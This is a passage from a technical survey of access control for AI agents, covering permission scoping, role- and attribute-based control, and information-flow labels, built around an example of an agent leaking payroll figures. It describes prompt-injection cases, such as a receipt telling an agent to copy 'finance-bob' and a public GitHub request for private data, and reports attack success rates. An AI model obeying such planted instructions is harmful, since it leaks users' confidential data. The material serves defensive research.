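Calculating the scopes exactly worked better than asking a language model to choose them. Three proprietary models, including GPT-5, found the minimal sufficient set in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20% to 34%. The researchers also checked real products and found that ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 functions when its advertised features needed 32. The extra access allowed it to change and delete messages, although it offered only reading.

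However, what counts as "least" privilege depends on how privilege is measured. A measure based on the number of functions treats deleting a message as no worse than listing one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether their optimum is unique. The approvals are also a burden. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the type of user.

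Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write the grant from the user's request. A grant is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, such as "allow Slack messages only to Alice", and the software blocks any call that no rule allows. As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new grant. The software then compares the two with an SMT solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If A(P) is the set of calls that grant P allows, a new grant P′ takes effect automatically only when

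A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval from a person or a preset rule, so the set of permitted calls can only shrink between approvals, even if an attacker has fooled the model that writes the grants.

On AgentDojo, where GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the grants, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without a loss of utility. To represent a careless user, the researchers had the software approve every expansion automatically, so the solver could not have stopped anything in that run. The 1.0% therefore measures how well GPT-4o wrote the grants. When a person reviewed the first grant and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the person had little to review.

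Researchers disagree about whether a model should write permissions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that a malicious tool result could lead Progent's model to loosen the agent's permissions. That criticism seems to concern a version without the solver. In the current version, the attack works only if a person or preset rule approves the added permissions. Mellafe Zuvic goes further and rules out any policy derived from a model's output, even one prepared in advance, because an attacker who can influence the call might also influence the rule used to check it.

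A middle position is to let a model propose the grant before it has read anything untrusted. Progent's first grant works this way, and it alone cut AgentDojo attacks to 2.5%. The system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does the same for coding agents by fixing an upper limit for the whole task before the model receives any text from the repository. This seems a reasonable compromise when the user is honest, but it does not protect against a request like the analyst's, which is harmless in intent but asks for exactly the two permissions that cause the leak.

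### Learning the grant from past runs

Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, derive permissions from an agent's earlier behaviour:

1. During a trial period, people use the agent normally, and the software records its tool calls and their inputs. The method assumes that nobody misuses the agent during this time.
2. The software draws a graph of the order in which the agent used its tools. An arrow connects two tools only if the second directly followed the first in a recorded run.
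3. For each tool, the software converts every recorded use into a list of 150 numbers, which describe things like the input, the result and the time of day, and groups similar uses together.
4. It turns each group into a rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helps to write a text pattern that covers the inputs in the group, and the software adds limits on quantities such as the length of the text.

A later call has to follow a path in the graph and also match a rule for its tool.

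The researchers tested AgentGuardian on two applications, one that researches topics and one that handles IT problems. It learned its rules from 60 harmless runs of each, and the researchers then tested it on 80 more harmless cases and 20 that broke the policy. It caught 18 of the 20, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. It wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 harmless cases, four because the input or the processing time was unusually long and four because the agent took a legitimate route that had not appeared in the learning runs. Another 6 harmless cases failed because the agent's model made mistakes, such as inventing file names, which AgentGuardian then blocked.

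The learned rules need human review. Patterns learned from only ten recorded runs accepted any text. Even an example rule that Abaev and colleagues present is looser than they describe. They say it restricts an agent to text files in two folders, but the printed pattern has a third alternative accepting any path that ends in ".txt" and has no spaces.

In the payroll example, AgentGuardian would probably allow the leak if the trial had included two ordinary tasks. In one, the agent reads payroll and emails the head of finance. In the other, it reads an invoice and emails the supplier. The graph would then permit an email after a payroll lookup, and the email tool's rules would permit the supplier's address. Because the software checks the path and the input separately, it would let the agent read payroll and then email the supplier, even though that sequence never occurred in the trial.

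*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) combines the last two methods. A model extracts limits from the user's request, such as the permitted recipient. Records of similar tasks supply a list of usual tools and typical totals for tool calls, changes to data and text processed. If an agent exceeds the 95th percentile of past runs on one of these totals, the software prompts it to reconsider. This catches damage that accumulates, such as when an agent keeps restarting a service it is allowed to restart. On DTap, a recent and difficult benchmark, RATION reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%. Limits on these totals would not affect the payroll email, because it involves so few calls.

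### The case against roles

Ordinary business software makes the requests its programmers wrote into it, so an administrator who gives a program the role "payroll reader" can find out in advance what it will do with the role. Wei and Xiong (2026) argue in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that RBAC depends on this predictability and that agents lack it because they choose their own requests as they work.

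People choose their own requests too, and RBAC has worked tolerably well for them. Du and colleagues suggest this is because most people act in good faith, the possibility of punishment deters many of the others, and nobody can do much in a minute. An agent works far faster, has no fear of consequences, and may take permitted actions that a person in the same role would rarely take. Banerjee adds that a role does not limit when or how often its holder acts. An agent with permission to process invoices can still do so late in the evening and after an unusual number of transactions.

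Some researchers therefore prefer attribute-based access control, whose rules refer to properties of the user, data, action and circumstances. Abaev and colleagues chose it for AgentGuardian because it can account for a call's inputs and context. Other researchers prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each permit something specific. A holder can narrow a capability before passing it on.

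Neither alternative automatically stops the payroll email. An attribute rule could forbid email to outside addresses, but it would also block every legitimate reply to a supplier. To block only the leak, the rule would need an attribute that describes what the agent has read or where the email's text came from. For this kind of leak, including that information in the check matters more than choosing between roles and attributes.

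### The AGAC model

Wei and Xiong propose a broader model called AGAC, short for Agentic Access Control. Its permissions refer to effects instead of tools. An effect specifies an action, a resource, the recipients if there are any, and an amount where that matters. "Send email" is a permission to use a tool, whereas "disclose the expense summary to Alice" is an effect. The model has five parts, which Wei and Xiong call planes:

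| Plane | What it controls | In the payroll example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Which effects the task may have | The agent may read two payroll rows and disclose a summary to the head of finance |
| Plan | Whether the agent's intended steps fit the grant | A plan that includes an email to the supplier does not fit |
| Delegation | What helper agents may do | A helper that checks the arithmetic cannot send the result anywhere |
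| Flow | Where data and anything derived from it may go | The average is subject to the same restriction as the salaries |
| State | Whether the permission still applies | The agent cannot use a grant that has expired or that someone has revoked |

Before allowing a call, the enforcement point looks up the call's effect contract, a signed list of every effect the call could have, including effects on other systems. It allows the call only if the grant contains every effect on the list, the grant's conditions hold, the recipient is allowed to receive the data, and the call fits within any remaining budget. It refuses calls that have no contract.

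Wei and Xiong give the example of a user who asks an agent to prepare a quarterly expense summary and send it to the user's manager, Alice. One of the receipts contains the text "also copy finance-bob". If the agent obeys, the contract for the resulting email includes disclosing the summary to Bob. The grant permits disclosure only to Alice, so the enforcement point blocks the email, however the model interpreted the instruction.

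The outcome in the payroll example depends on who writes the grant. In the table above, the company allows payroll summaries to go only to the head of finance. If the software had turned the analyst's request directly into a grant, the grant would have included disclosure to the supplier, and AGAC would have permitted the email. In Wei and Xiong's design, the service that issues grants also considers the organization's policy and the user's own privileges. The organization has to specify in that policy who may receive payroll information.

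Wei and Xiong prove, among other results about the model, that text in the agent's data cannot add an effect to those in the grant. The proofs assume that every effect passes through an enforcement point and that every contract lists everything its call can do. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that the second condition is hard to meet for outside services whose workings are hidden. They have not yet measured a working deployment.

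Wei and Xiong compared 55 recent systems with the model and found none that covers all five planes. They assign MiniScope to the plan plane, AgentGuardian to the grant plane, and Progent to the grant and delegation planes. Hardly any system handles the state plane, for example by keeping one spending limit across several services. Three guidance documents, including ones from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, touch on all five planes, but Wei and Xiong regard them as operational advice with no rule that software could check. Since they chose the planes themselves, the absence of a complete system is weak evidence that AGAC is the right model. The comparison is more useful for showing what an organization would still lack if it installed any one of these tools.

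### Roles as an outer limit

Few of these critics would abolish roles. Banerjee still considers RBAC the correct baseline for what an account may do in general. Wei and Xiong describe AGAC as an extension of earlier models and note that an organization could derive the permitted effects from roles and so keep administering them as it does under RBAC. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, uses roles to set the maximum permissions and a classifier to select narrower ones for each task. Progent similarly has a layer of fixed rules, and a model-written grant cannot permit anything they forbid.

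This arrangement is practical because people can review the roles. An organization might have thousands of agent tasks a day, each with a different grant, and nobody will read them all, but it might have only a few dozen agent roles, which an administrator can review every quarter. If a model writes a bad grant, or a learned rule is too loose, the role still limits the damage. In the earlier table, the agent could not pay invoices even though the task grant allowed it.

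Giving an agent its own role works only if the role stays narrow. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent a broad "Reader" role for a pilot, add write access when the work expands, and never go back to remove the permissions the agent doesn't need. It also advises organizations to examine permissions in combination, because several reasonable roles can together allow a harmful chain of actions.

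### After the agent has read the data

Even with an exact role and task grant, the analyst's agent would have permission to read staff payroll and email suppliers. The company could narrow these permissions to two rows of the table, one supplier's address and a single message within ten minutes. The agent could respect all of these limits and still send the supplier the average. Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope does not prevent misuse within a scope the user has granted, and Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires.

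Noyan's design can also forbid combinations of permissions, but banning payroll access together with email to suppliers would also block harmless tasks, much as mutually exclusive roles do. For example, an agent could not prepare a payroll report for the head of finance and separately confirm a delivery date with a supplier in the same task. The combination is harmful only when payroll data ends up in an email to a supplier, and a list of permissions does not record whether that has happened.

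Permissions also apply to the place where data is stored. "Read staff payroll" protects the payroll table but not the sentence the agent wrote about the two engineers. If the agent saves that sentence in a shared folder, anyone who can open the folder can read it, and no system will check whether they have access to payroll.

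## Labels that say who may receive the data

A label records how sensitive a piece of data is or who may receive it. It is attached to the data itself, not to the table or folder that holds it, and software applies the same restriction to anything derived from that data. Before any data leaves, an enforcement point (the program that allows or blocks each tool call) compares the label with the recipients. If the payroll table has such a label, the sentence about the two engineers gets it too, and keeps it in a shared folder or an email.

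The idea is much older than AI agents. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning pointed out that most access control mechanisms controlled immediate access to a file but did not control where the information could go next.

### Levels and reader sets

Most confidentiality labels are either levels or reader sets. A level comes from an ordered list, such as Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted, and a person cleared for one level may receive data at that level or below. A reader set, such as {analyst, head of finance}, lists the people or groups who may receive the data.

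Levels are easy to administer, but they cannot separate one subject from another. Someone cleared for Restricted payroll data would also be cleared for Restricted medical data. Military systems therefore add subject categories, and a reader needs clearance for every category on an item. Four levels and eight categories give 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 possible labels, but *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) describes a military scheme of this size that used only 21 of them.

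Reader sets are more precise and match how email and shared documents already work, but someone has to keep the lists up to date.

Privacy researchers developed a related idea called a sticky policy, a set of conditions that stays attached to personal data as it moves between organizations. For example, a company could send salary data to a pension provider on condition that the provider uses it only to calculate contributions and deletes it after a year. A reader set can include the provider but cannot specify the purpose or the deadline.

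### How labels combine

When an agent derives something from two items, a and b, the result takes the higher level or the intersection of the reader sets:

level(result) = max(level(a), level(b))

readers(result) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

The release test for reader sets is that every recipient must be a permitted reader:

recipients ⊆ readers(result)

Suppose the analyst and the head of finance may read the payroll table, while the analyst and the engineering manager may read a list of projects. Only the analyst may read a report based on both.

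Denning showed that levels, categories and reader sets all follow the same mathematics. She wrote A → B if information labeled A may flow to a place labeled B, and A ⊕ B for the label of anything derived from both A and B. The combined label has to meet two conditions:

- A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B, so the combined label is at least as strict as each of its sources.
- If A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C, so the combined label is no stricter than it needs to be.

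A label that meets both conditions is called the least upper bound of A and B. A finite set of labels is called a lattice if it has a least restrictive label and every pair of labels has a least upper bound.

Denning also showed that if each operation respects the labels, so does any sequence of operations. Ordinary RBAC lacks this property, which is why the three permitted steps in the payroll example can together leak data. With labels, the check on the email reflects the payroll lookup, because the restriction on the salaries carries over to the average. This works only if the software tracks which data the average came from. A language model can use anything in its context, so the simplest safe assumption is that its output derives from everything it has read in the session.

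Because a combined label must be no stricter than necessary, a supplier that may receive each of two facts separately may also receive both together, even if the combination reveals something that neither fact does alone. Lahjouji and Colaco call this compositional leakage. Labels prevent it only if the organization puts a stricter label on at least one of the facts.

### Stricter rules for programs than for people

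In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula turned levels into rules for what a running program may read and write. In Sandhu's simplified version, λ(s) is the label of a program s and λ(o) is the label of an object o, such as a file:

- s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).
- s may write to o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o).

The rule about writing keeps a program from copying secrets into a less protected place. In Sandhu's example, Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Harry gives Dick a text editor that works normally but secretly copies the file for Harry. If Tom's file is Secret and Harry has no clearance, the editor can save the copy only in a place labeled Secret or higher, where Harry cannot open it.

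The rule about writing applies to programs, not people. An organization trusts someone with Secret clearance to leave secrets out of an ordinary letter, but a program might contain hidden instructions. The rule should also cover an AI agent, because a prompt injection can make it behave like Harry's editor. A company could reasonably let the analyst write to suppliers freely while restricting what the analyst's agent may send them.

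A fixed label would restrict the agent too much, though, because it would have the same effect as banning the combination of payroll access and email to suppliers. In Denning's model, a program's label can instead depend on what it has accessed so far. The agent could then email suppliers until it read the payroll table.

### Integrity labels

An integrity label records whether data comes from a trusted source. In Sandhu's payroll example, confidentiality means employees cannot find out their boss's salary, and integrity means they cannot change their own. Kenneth Biba, also in the 1970s, proposed the basic rule that low-integrity information must not flow into high-integrity objects. For an agent, this means anything influenced by an untrusted source is itself untrusted. A company could then forbid its agents to make payments based on untrusted text, such as a supplier's invoice.

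Integrity needs its own label because it is independent of secrecy. A web page can be public and untrusted, while the payroll table is restricted and trusted. Sandhu notes that if a system used one label for both, the two sets of rules would conflict, and a program could read and write only objects with the same label as its own.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* (2026) shows how the two kinds of label work together on GitHub, a service where programmers store and discuss code. An attacker posts a request in a public project, asking for information from a private project to be added as a comment. The request is labeled public and untrusted, and the private project's files are labeled private and trusted. Once an agent has read both, its context is labeled private and untrusted, and a policy forbids the agent from posting publicly.

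The confidentiality label alone could have blocked that comment. Some more lenient policies also check the integrity label and let the agent publish if it has read nothing untrusted, because no outsider can then have planted the instruction.

### Attaching roles to data

RBAC already records much of what a reader set needs. In the notation from the first section, PA lists which permissions go with which role, so the initial label for the payroll table can be

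readers(payroll) = { r : (read payroll, r) ∈ PA }

If two roles have this permission, the label is {Payroll Analyst, Head of Finance}. The agent's role still determines which tools it may use. When it tries to send an email, the enforcement point makes the ordinary RBAC check and then checks whether every recipient holds a role on the label. The average can go to the head of finance but not to the supplier. If the agent has not read any payroll data, it can still write to the supplier about a delivery.

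Problems arise when an agent combines data from two departments. Suppose it writes a report from absence records, which only the HR role may read, and department budgets, which only the Finance role may read. Intersecting the role names gives

{HR} ∩ {Finance} = ∅

so nobody may read the report. But Ben, who holds both roles, may read both sources, and there is no reason to keep the report from him. The mistake is to apply a rule meant for sets of people to the names of roles, when the same person can hold several roles.

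One solution is to keep the two conditions side by side. The label becomes a list of role sets C₁, …, Cₙ, and combining two labels joins their lists. A person u may receive the data if

roles(u) ∩ Cᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

In other words, u needs at least one suitable role for each source. Another solution is to replace each role with the people who hold it before calculating the intersection. If Ana and Ben work in HR, and Ben and Chloe work in Finance, the methods compare like this:

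| Method | Label on the report | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Intersect the role names | ∅ | Nobody |
| Keep both conditions | HR and Finance | Ben |
| Expand the roles into people | {Ben} | Ben |

*Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (Myers and Liskov, 2000) keeps the conditions separate. Each condition in a label has an owner and a set of readers, who can be people, groups or roles, and a reader has to satisfy all the conditions. Each owner can relax only its own condition, so HR could let more people read its part of the report without overriding Finance.

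*Disjunction Category Labels* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2011) writes such labels as logical formulas. If Legal may also read the absence records, the report's label is "(HR or Legal) and Finance". A long task could produce a long formula, but ordinary logic removes redundant conditions. For example, "HR and (HR or Finance)" simplifies to "HR".

Keeping the conditions helps when people change jobs. If Ben leaves HR, a system that checks his current roles will deny him the report, but a list of names made last week will still include him. Names are more convenient for services such as email, where recipients are individual addresses. An organization can get both benefits by storing roles in the label and looking up their members just before each release.

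Some organizations use dynamic separation of duty to prevent anyone from having the HR and Finance roles active at the same time. Ben could then read each source in a separate session, but the report would show him data from both at once. The organization has to decide whether its rule is meant to restrict what Ben knows or only what he can do.

### Building mandatory access control from roles

Rules like Bell and LaPadula's are called mandatory access control, because users cannot override them. In the 1990s, researchers asked whether RBAC could enforce such rules without a separate system. Osborn, Sandhu and Munawer (2000), in *Configuring Role-Based Access Control to Enforce Mandatory and Discretionary Access Control Policies*, credit Nyanchama and Osborn with the first answer, in 1996. Sandhu (1996), in *Role Hierarchies and Constraints for Lattice-Based Access Controls*, then found a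 more flexible construction, which Osborn and colleagues refined:

1. For every label, an administrator creates a read role and a write role, such as Restricted-Read and Restricted-Write.
2. Each object's read permission goes to the read role for its label, and its write permission goes to the matching write role.
3. Higher read roles inherit the permissions of lower ones. Write roles work the other way round, so that Public-Write includes permission to write at every level.
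4. Every session must have exactly one read role and the write role for the same label.

A Restricted session can read payroll but can write only to Restricted destinations. A Public session can email a supplier but cannot read payroll. Osborn and colleagues prove that the construction enforces Bell and LaPadula's rules for any lattice.

The finance agent in the payroll example breaks the requirement for matching roles, because it can read at the Restricted level and write at the Public level. Sandhu's 1996 paper includes a variation, based on earlier military models, that allows this by giving a program a "trusted range" between the highest level it may read and the lowest it may write. By giving the agent both permissions with no further check, the company trusts it not to leak data. The tests of oversharing described earlier suggest that this trust is not justified.

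Osborn, in *Mandatory Access Control and Role-Based Access Control Revisited*, works in the opposite direction, asking whether an organization's existing roles can be assigned without violating mandatory rules. This is probably the more useful question for a company that already has hundreds of roles. Any role that combines access to sensitive data with an outbound tool (one that can send data to a new audience) needs to be split or given an additional check.

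The matching-role construction shows that labels are compatible with RBAC, but it is too rigid for many agent tasks. It assumes fixed labels and a chosen level for each session. An agent that had to read payroll and write to a supplier in the same task would need two sessions, and nothing from the Restricted session could reach the Public one. Checking the label on each message is less restrictive.

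### Microsoft's email example

Microsoft describes an agent that answers email for a user named Alex. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco has also written to Alex, but he isn't authorized to see the figures yet. An agent that tries to be helpful might include them in its reply to Marco.

Each email's reader set consists of the people on it. Once the agent has read both emails, the label on its reply is

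{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in this set, so the agent cannot send him the reply without human approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the calculation would be

{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

and the agent could reply to him on its own. Neither calculation depends on how the agent words the sales figures, so paraphrasing them would not get around the check.

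The example also shows how easily this method can block harmless messages. With the label {Alex}, the agent could not thank Priya for her email, because it had also read Marco's. The payroll example has the same problem. If only the analyst and the supplier may read the supplier's question, a summary based on that question and the payroll table has the label {analyst}, and the agent cannot send it to the head of finance. The company could avoid this by letting all finance staff read ordinary supplier mail.

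Microsoft has built prototypes of the necessary software, following research by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, on a system called Fides. Tools return labels along with their results, and the agent's software passes the labels on to later tool calls. Microsoft gives a sample policy for messages to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat service:

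1. If nothing untrusted has influenced the call, allow it.
2. Otherwise, look up the channel's members and compare them with the permitted readers. If every member is a permitted reader, allow the message.
3. If not, ask a person to approve it and show which members would gain access.

This policy protects against prompt injection, but not fully against honest mistakes. Suppose the analyst types the supplier's question instead of forwarding the email, and the agent then reads only the trusted payroll table. The policy would let the agent post the average in a channel that includes the supplier, without checking the readers. A company can prevent this kind of leak by removing the exception for trusted contexts and comparing the readers every time.

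Looking up the channel's members is still an important improvement on checking only the person who started the task. Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, describes a chief financial officer's agent that reveals executive pay to junior analysts in a shared channel. The agent was allowed to retrieve the data, but nothing checked who would read the answer. Okta, the identity-software company that published the article, recommends working out what every recipient may see before the agent retrieves anything. This keeps forbidden data out of the agent's context, but only if the audience is known in advance. In a longer task, the agent may not choose a recipient until it has read the data.

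### Where labels come from

The calculations above are exact, but their results are only as good as the original labels. An organization has four main sources for these, each with typical errors:

| Source | How it supplies a label | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Existing permissions | Software copies the list of people who can open a file or email | The file was already open to too many people |
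| Data catalog | A data owner classifies a table or column, and everything read from it gets that label | The catalog omits a new column or an exported copy |
| Sensitive-data detector | Software searches the text for sensitive items | The detector misses unusual items or flags harmless ones |
| People | An author or owner marks a document | The person forgets, or chooses a high level to be safe |

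Existing permissions are the easiest source to use because the organization already maintains them. GitHub's server can label files from private projects as private and trusted, and files from public projects as public and untrusted. However, any mistakes in the permissions carry over to the labels. If someone has saved a payroll spreadsheet in a folder that the whole company can open, the label will allow the whole company to receive it. A catalog or detector might catch this, and when two sources disagree, applying both restrictions is the safe choice.

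Many tools return no labels. For these, Microsoft suggests assuming that everything in a tool's input may affect its output. It also suggests treating results from the open internet as untrusted and results that require a login as private. These defaults need little work but are crude. More precise labels require a developer to describe each tool's output, write a function that calculates the label, and choose a policy. An organization with several hundred tools would probably do this only for the ones that handle sensitive data or send it outside.

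### Missing, outdated and overly strict labels

Treating data as public when its label is missing keeps the agent working but may cause a leak. Wei and Xiong recommend assuming that unlabeled data carries every restriction it could have picked up, and requiring an authorized decision to release it. However, one unlabeled tool can then block a whole task.

Software should also distinguish a missing label from an empty one. In Myers and Liskov's model, a label with no conditions means that anyone may read the data. That is sensible when a program has deliberately marked the data as public, but dangerous when a tool has failed to supply a label. An empty reader set means that nobody may read the data. A developer who used an empty list for all three cases would eventually publish something by accident.

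Labels can also become outdated. Looking up roles when data is released accounts for people who have changed jobs, but not for data that has become more sensitive since the agent read it. For example, a draft budget might be open to all managers on Monday and restricted to the board on Tuesday. If an agent read it on Monday, the agent's copy will still have the old label unless the software checks the source again.

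The record of who receives an output can be wrong too. Myers and Liskov give the example of a printer, whose label has to include everyone who can pick up the pages. Mailing lists and chat channels have the same problem, with larger audiences. Microsoft's sample policy checks the current members of a channel, but in many chat services people who join later can read old messages. For example, a salary posted in a channel of three finance managers could reach a contractor who joins the following month.

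Labels that are too strict cause over-blocking. If a company puts one Restricted label on its whole HR database, an agent that looks up a job title faces the same limits as one that looks up a salary. Employees then have to approve many harmless messages, and Microsoft warns that frequent approvals make people less vigilant. Labeling columns separately would help only if the software can keep the values separate after the agent has read them.

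A label that is correct for the source data can be too strict for what an agent derives from it. An average over 2,000 employees reveals very little about any one of them, but the combining rules give it the same label as the average over two engineers. The rules can only preserve or tighten a restriction, so someone with the authority to relax it has to decide that the 2,000-employee average is safe to release.

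## Keeping a record of sensitivity for the whole session

An agent's output may derive from anything it has read, so software can keep a session state for each workflow session. The session state records the most restrictive labels the agent has encountered so far, and the enforcement point checks it before every later call.

A level that can only rise is called a high-water mark. Clark Weissman introduced the idea in 1969. In his scheme, an open file took on the highest level in use at the time, so a dictionary consulted during work on a Secret report became Secret too. The main drawback was that files gradually drifted towards the top level. A session record limits this drift to one task, because the next session starts again at the lowest level.

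Schneider and colleagues describe a modern version called the Dynamic Security Control Compositor. It checks a set of tools before the session starts and then tracks what the agent reads.

### What each tool declares

Every tool needs a policy with six parts. The table shows them for the two tools in the payroll example, with values from the compositor's sample catalog.

| Part | What it records | Database query tool | Email tool |
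|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Settings for numbered NIST security controls | AC-3 and AC-6 at Restrict | SC-7 at Deny, SC-8 at Restrict |
| Level | The most sensitive data the tool handles | Confidential | Internal |
| No-sending flag | Whether the tool's data must stay inside the organization | Not set | Not set |
| Direction | Whether the tool sends data out, receives it, or both | Internal only | Outbound |
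| Zones | The parts of the network where the tool may run | Not listed | Not listed |
| Lifetime | The longest session it may take part in | 24 hours | 48 hours |

The controls come from SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security requirements. SC-7, for example, covers protecting the organization's boundary. Each control is set to Allow, Restrict or Deny, from least to most strict. The level describes what a tool could handle, not what it will read in a particular session.

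### The check before the session starts

When an agent requests a session with a set of tools, the compositor combines their policies in four steps:

1. It looks for contradictions, such as one policy that forbids sending data outside and another that permits work on the public internet.
2. For each control, it takes the strictest setting that any tool declares. A single Deny overrides any number of Allows.
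3. It combines the rules about data, as shown below. It rejects the set if no common zone remains. It also rejects any set that has an outbound tool together with either the no-sending flag or a combined level of Confidential or higher.
4. It compares the results of steps 2 and 3. If the set has an outbound tool and a combined level above Public, a Deny on any control over boundaries or information flow leads to rejection.

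The calculations in step 3 are

level = max(C₀, C₁, …, Cₙ)

flag = max(φ₁, …, φₙ)

zones = Z₁ ∩ … ∩ Zₙ

where Cᵢ, φᵢ and Zᵢ are the level, flag and zones of tool i. C₀ is the level of the input data if the organization knows it, and Public if not. An accepted session gets the shortest lifetime of any of its tools.

The compositor has two modes. In clearance mode, the default, step 3 also requires every tool's own level to be at least as high as the combined level. Taint mode drops this requirement, so a tool declared for Internal data may process Confidential data, as long as the result stays Confidential.

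Because the calculations use only maxima, minima and intersections, adding a tool can tighten the combined policy but never loosen it. A rejected set therefore stays rejected when more tools are added. Schneider and colleagues conclude that a reviewer who extends an approved set needs to consider only what the new tool contributes. The software still has to check the whole set, because testing pairs can miss a conflict. For example, if three tools may run in zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, each pair shares a zone, but no zone is common to all three.

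The compositor rejects the payroll task at this stage in both modes, because the database tool handles Confidential data and the email tool is outbound. This prevents the leak, but it also stops the agent from emailing a payroll summary to the head of finance, since the email tool counts as outbound whoever the recipient is. With the sample catalog, step 4 would, if applied literally, reject even a session with only the email tool, because that tool has an Internal level and a Deny on SC-7.

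### The record while the agent works

The check at the start uses only what tools declare. An agent may later open a file that is more sensitive than its tool's declared level, so the compositor also looks up a level and an optional no-sending flag for each resource at the moment of access. The session's level C and flag φ start at Public and 0. When the agent accesses a resource with level Cᵣ and flag φᵣ, the record changes to

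C ← max(C, Cᵣ)

φ ← max(φ, φᵣ)

Neither value can go down again before the session ends. Before each call, the software applies three guards, and any one of them can end the session:

- The session's flag is set and the requested tool is outbound.
- The resource in the current call has the flag, and the session's set of tools includes an outbound one.
- The combined policy from the first check forbids sending, and the requested tool is outbound.

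Suppose the company in the payroll example uses only this second part and has labeled the payroll table Confidential with the no-sending flag.

| Step | Record afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Session starts | Public, no flag | |
| Agent reads two salaries | Confidential, flag set | Allowed, if only the first guard applies |
| Agent writes the sentence with the average | Unchanged | No check takes place |
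| Agent mails the sentence to the supplier | Unchanged | The first guard blocks the email and ends the session |

Rewording or averaging the salaries makes no difference, as with reader sets. But the session record doesn't list recipients, so after the payroll lookup the agent cannot write to the supplier even about a delivery date.

The second guard makes the result less certain because the session's set of tools could mean two things. If it means the tools approved at the start, the guard ends the session as soon as the agent tries to read the salaries, because the email tool is in the set. Schneider and colleagues describe a similar salary query that succeeds, so they may have meant only the tools already used. An organization that built the system would have to choose between these readings. The stricter one would stop an agent with access to email from summarizing payroll for the analyst.

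### How much the compositor blocks

Schneider and colleagues applied the first check to every combination in a catalog of 32 tools. Ten represent common company systems, such as a database, a wiki and Slack, and 22 copy a coding agent's tools. The tools share 16 policies.

| Combinations | Total | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
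| Triples of policies | 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |
| Ordered pairs of tools | 992 | 704 (71.0%) | 322 (32.5%) |
| Triples of tools | 4,960 | 4,499 (90.7%) | 2,350 (47.4%) |

These are shares of possible combinations, not of attacks stopped or tasks interrupted. They count a rare combination the same as one agents use all day, and they depend on the catalog, as Schneider and colleagues acknowledge. In clearance mode, 91 of the 95 blocked pairs have different levels. If every policy had the same level, the clearance requirement would block nothing.

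The taint-mode figure of 42.5% reflects the mix of policies in the catalog, which has 4 outbound policies and 12 internal-only ones. The compositor blocks all 48 pairs that combine one of each. The other 3 blocked pairs combine email with another outbound policy. Adding four more policies like the one for Slack would raise the blocked share to 54.2%, even if the method and the agents' work stayed the same.

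For this catalog, taint mode is equivalent to a fixed rule that no session may have both an internal tool and an outbound tool. An administrator could write that rule with mutually exclusive roles, and it would block the same legitimate work. Taint mode is more useful than the fixed rule only when a catalog has finer distinctions, such as separate tools for public and confidential documents.

Schneider and colleagues demonstrate the runtime record on three scenarios but do not measure attack success or task completion. In the first, an agent reads public documents, queries a product catalog, runs a script and posts a summary to Slack. It finishes because everything it reads is public. In the second, an agent queries salaries and then tries to upload a file to the cloud, and the first guard stops it. In the third, an agent reads a restricted legal memo and then tries to contact an outside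 service, with the same result.

### Where the two checks disagree

With the published catalog, the first check would reject all three scenarios before they began. The second scenario needs both the database tool, which is declared Confidential, and the outbound upload tool, and the check rejects that combination in both modes. The third fails for the same reason. So does the harmless first scenario, because the tools that read documents, query databases and run scripts are all declared Confidential, even when a session uses them only on public data. Schneider and colleagues present the runtime part separately from the first check, so this conflict does not appear in their results.

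Only the outbound tools for web requests, Slack and cloud uploads can pass the first check, and only in a session with no other kind of tool. The runtime record would then matter only if one of these tools opened something sensitive. A company could make the two parts work together by adding a document reader with a declared level of Public. An agent could then have this reader and Slack in one session, and the runtime record would catch a sensitive file in a folder meant to be public.

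However, it would catch that file only if the file had the no-sending flag. All three guards test for a ban on sending, and none tests the session's level. Suppose the agent opens a Confidential file whose owner has not set the optional flag. The session's level rises to Confidential, but the flag stays at 0, so the agent can post the contents to Slack. The first check would have refused an outbound tool at that level. This combination of labels is not unusual, since five of the six Confidential tool policies in the sample catalog leave the flag unset. An easy fix would be a fourth guard that refuses any outbound call once the session's level reaches Confidential.

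The guards also don't cover data that moves within the organization. Clearance mode can use the declared levels to keep Confidential database results from reaching a planning tool cleared only for Internal data, but no guard applies if a sensitive record appears unexpectedly at runtime.

### Who writes the policies

Schneider and colleagues propose that a central security team define the levels and controls and set minimum levels, while the developers of each tool write its policy. The developers know best what data the tool handles, but they have a reason to choose the most permissive policy that keeps it working, so the central team audits them. The policies need regular review because new versions of a tool can do new things.

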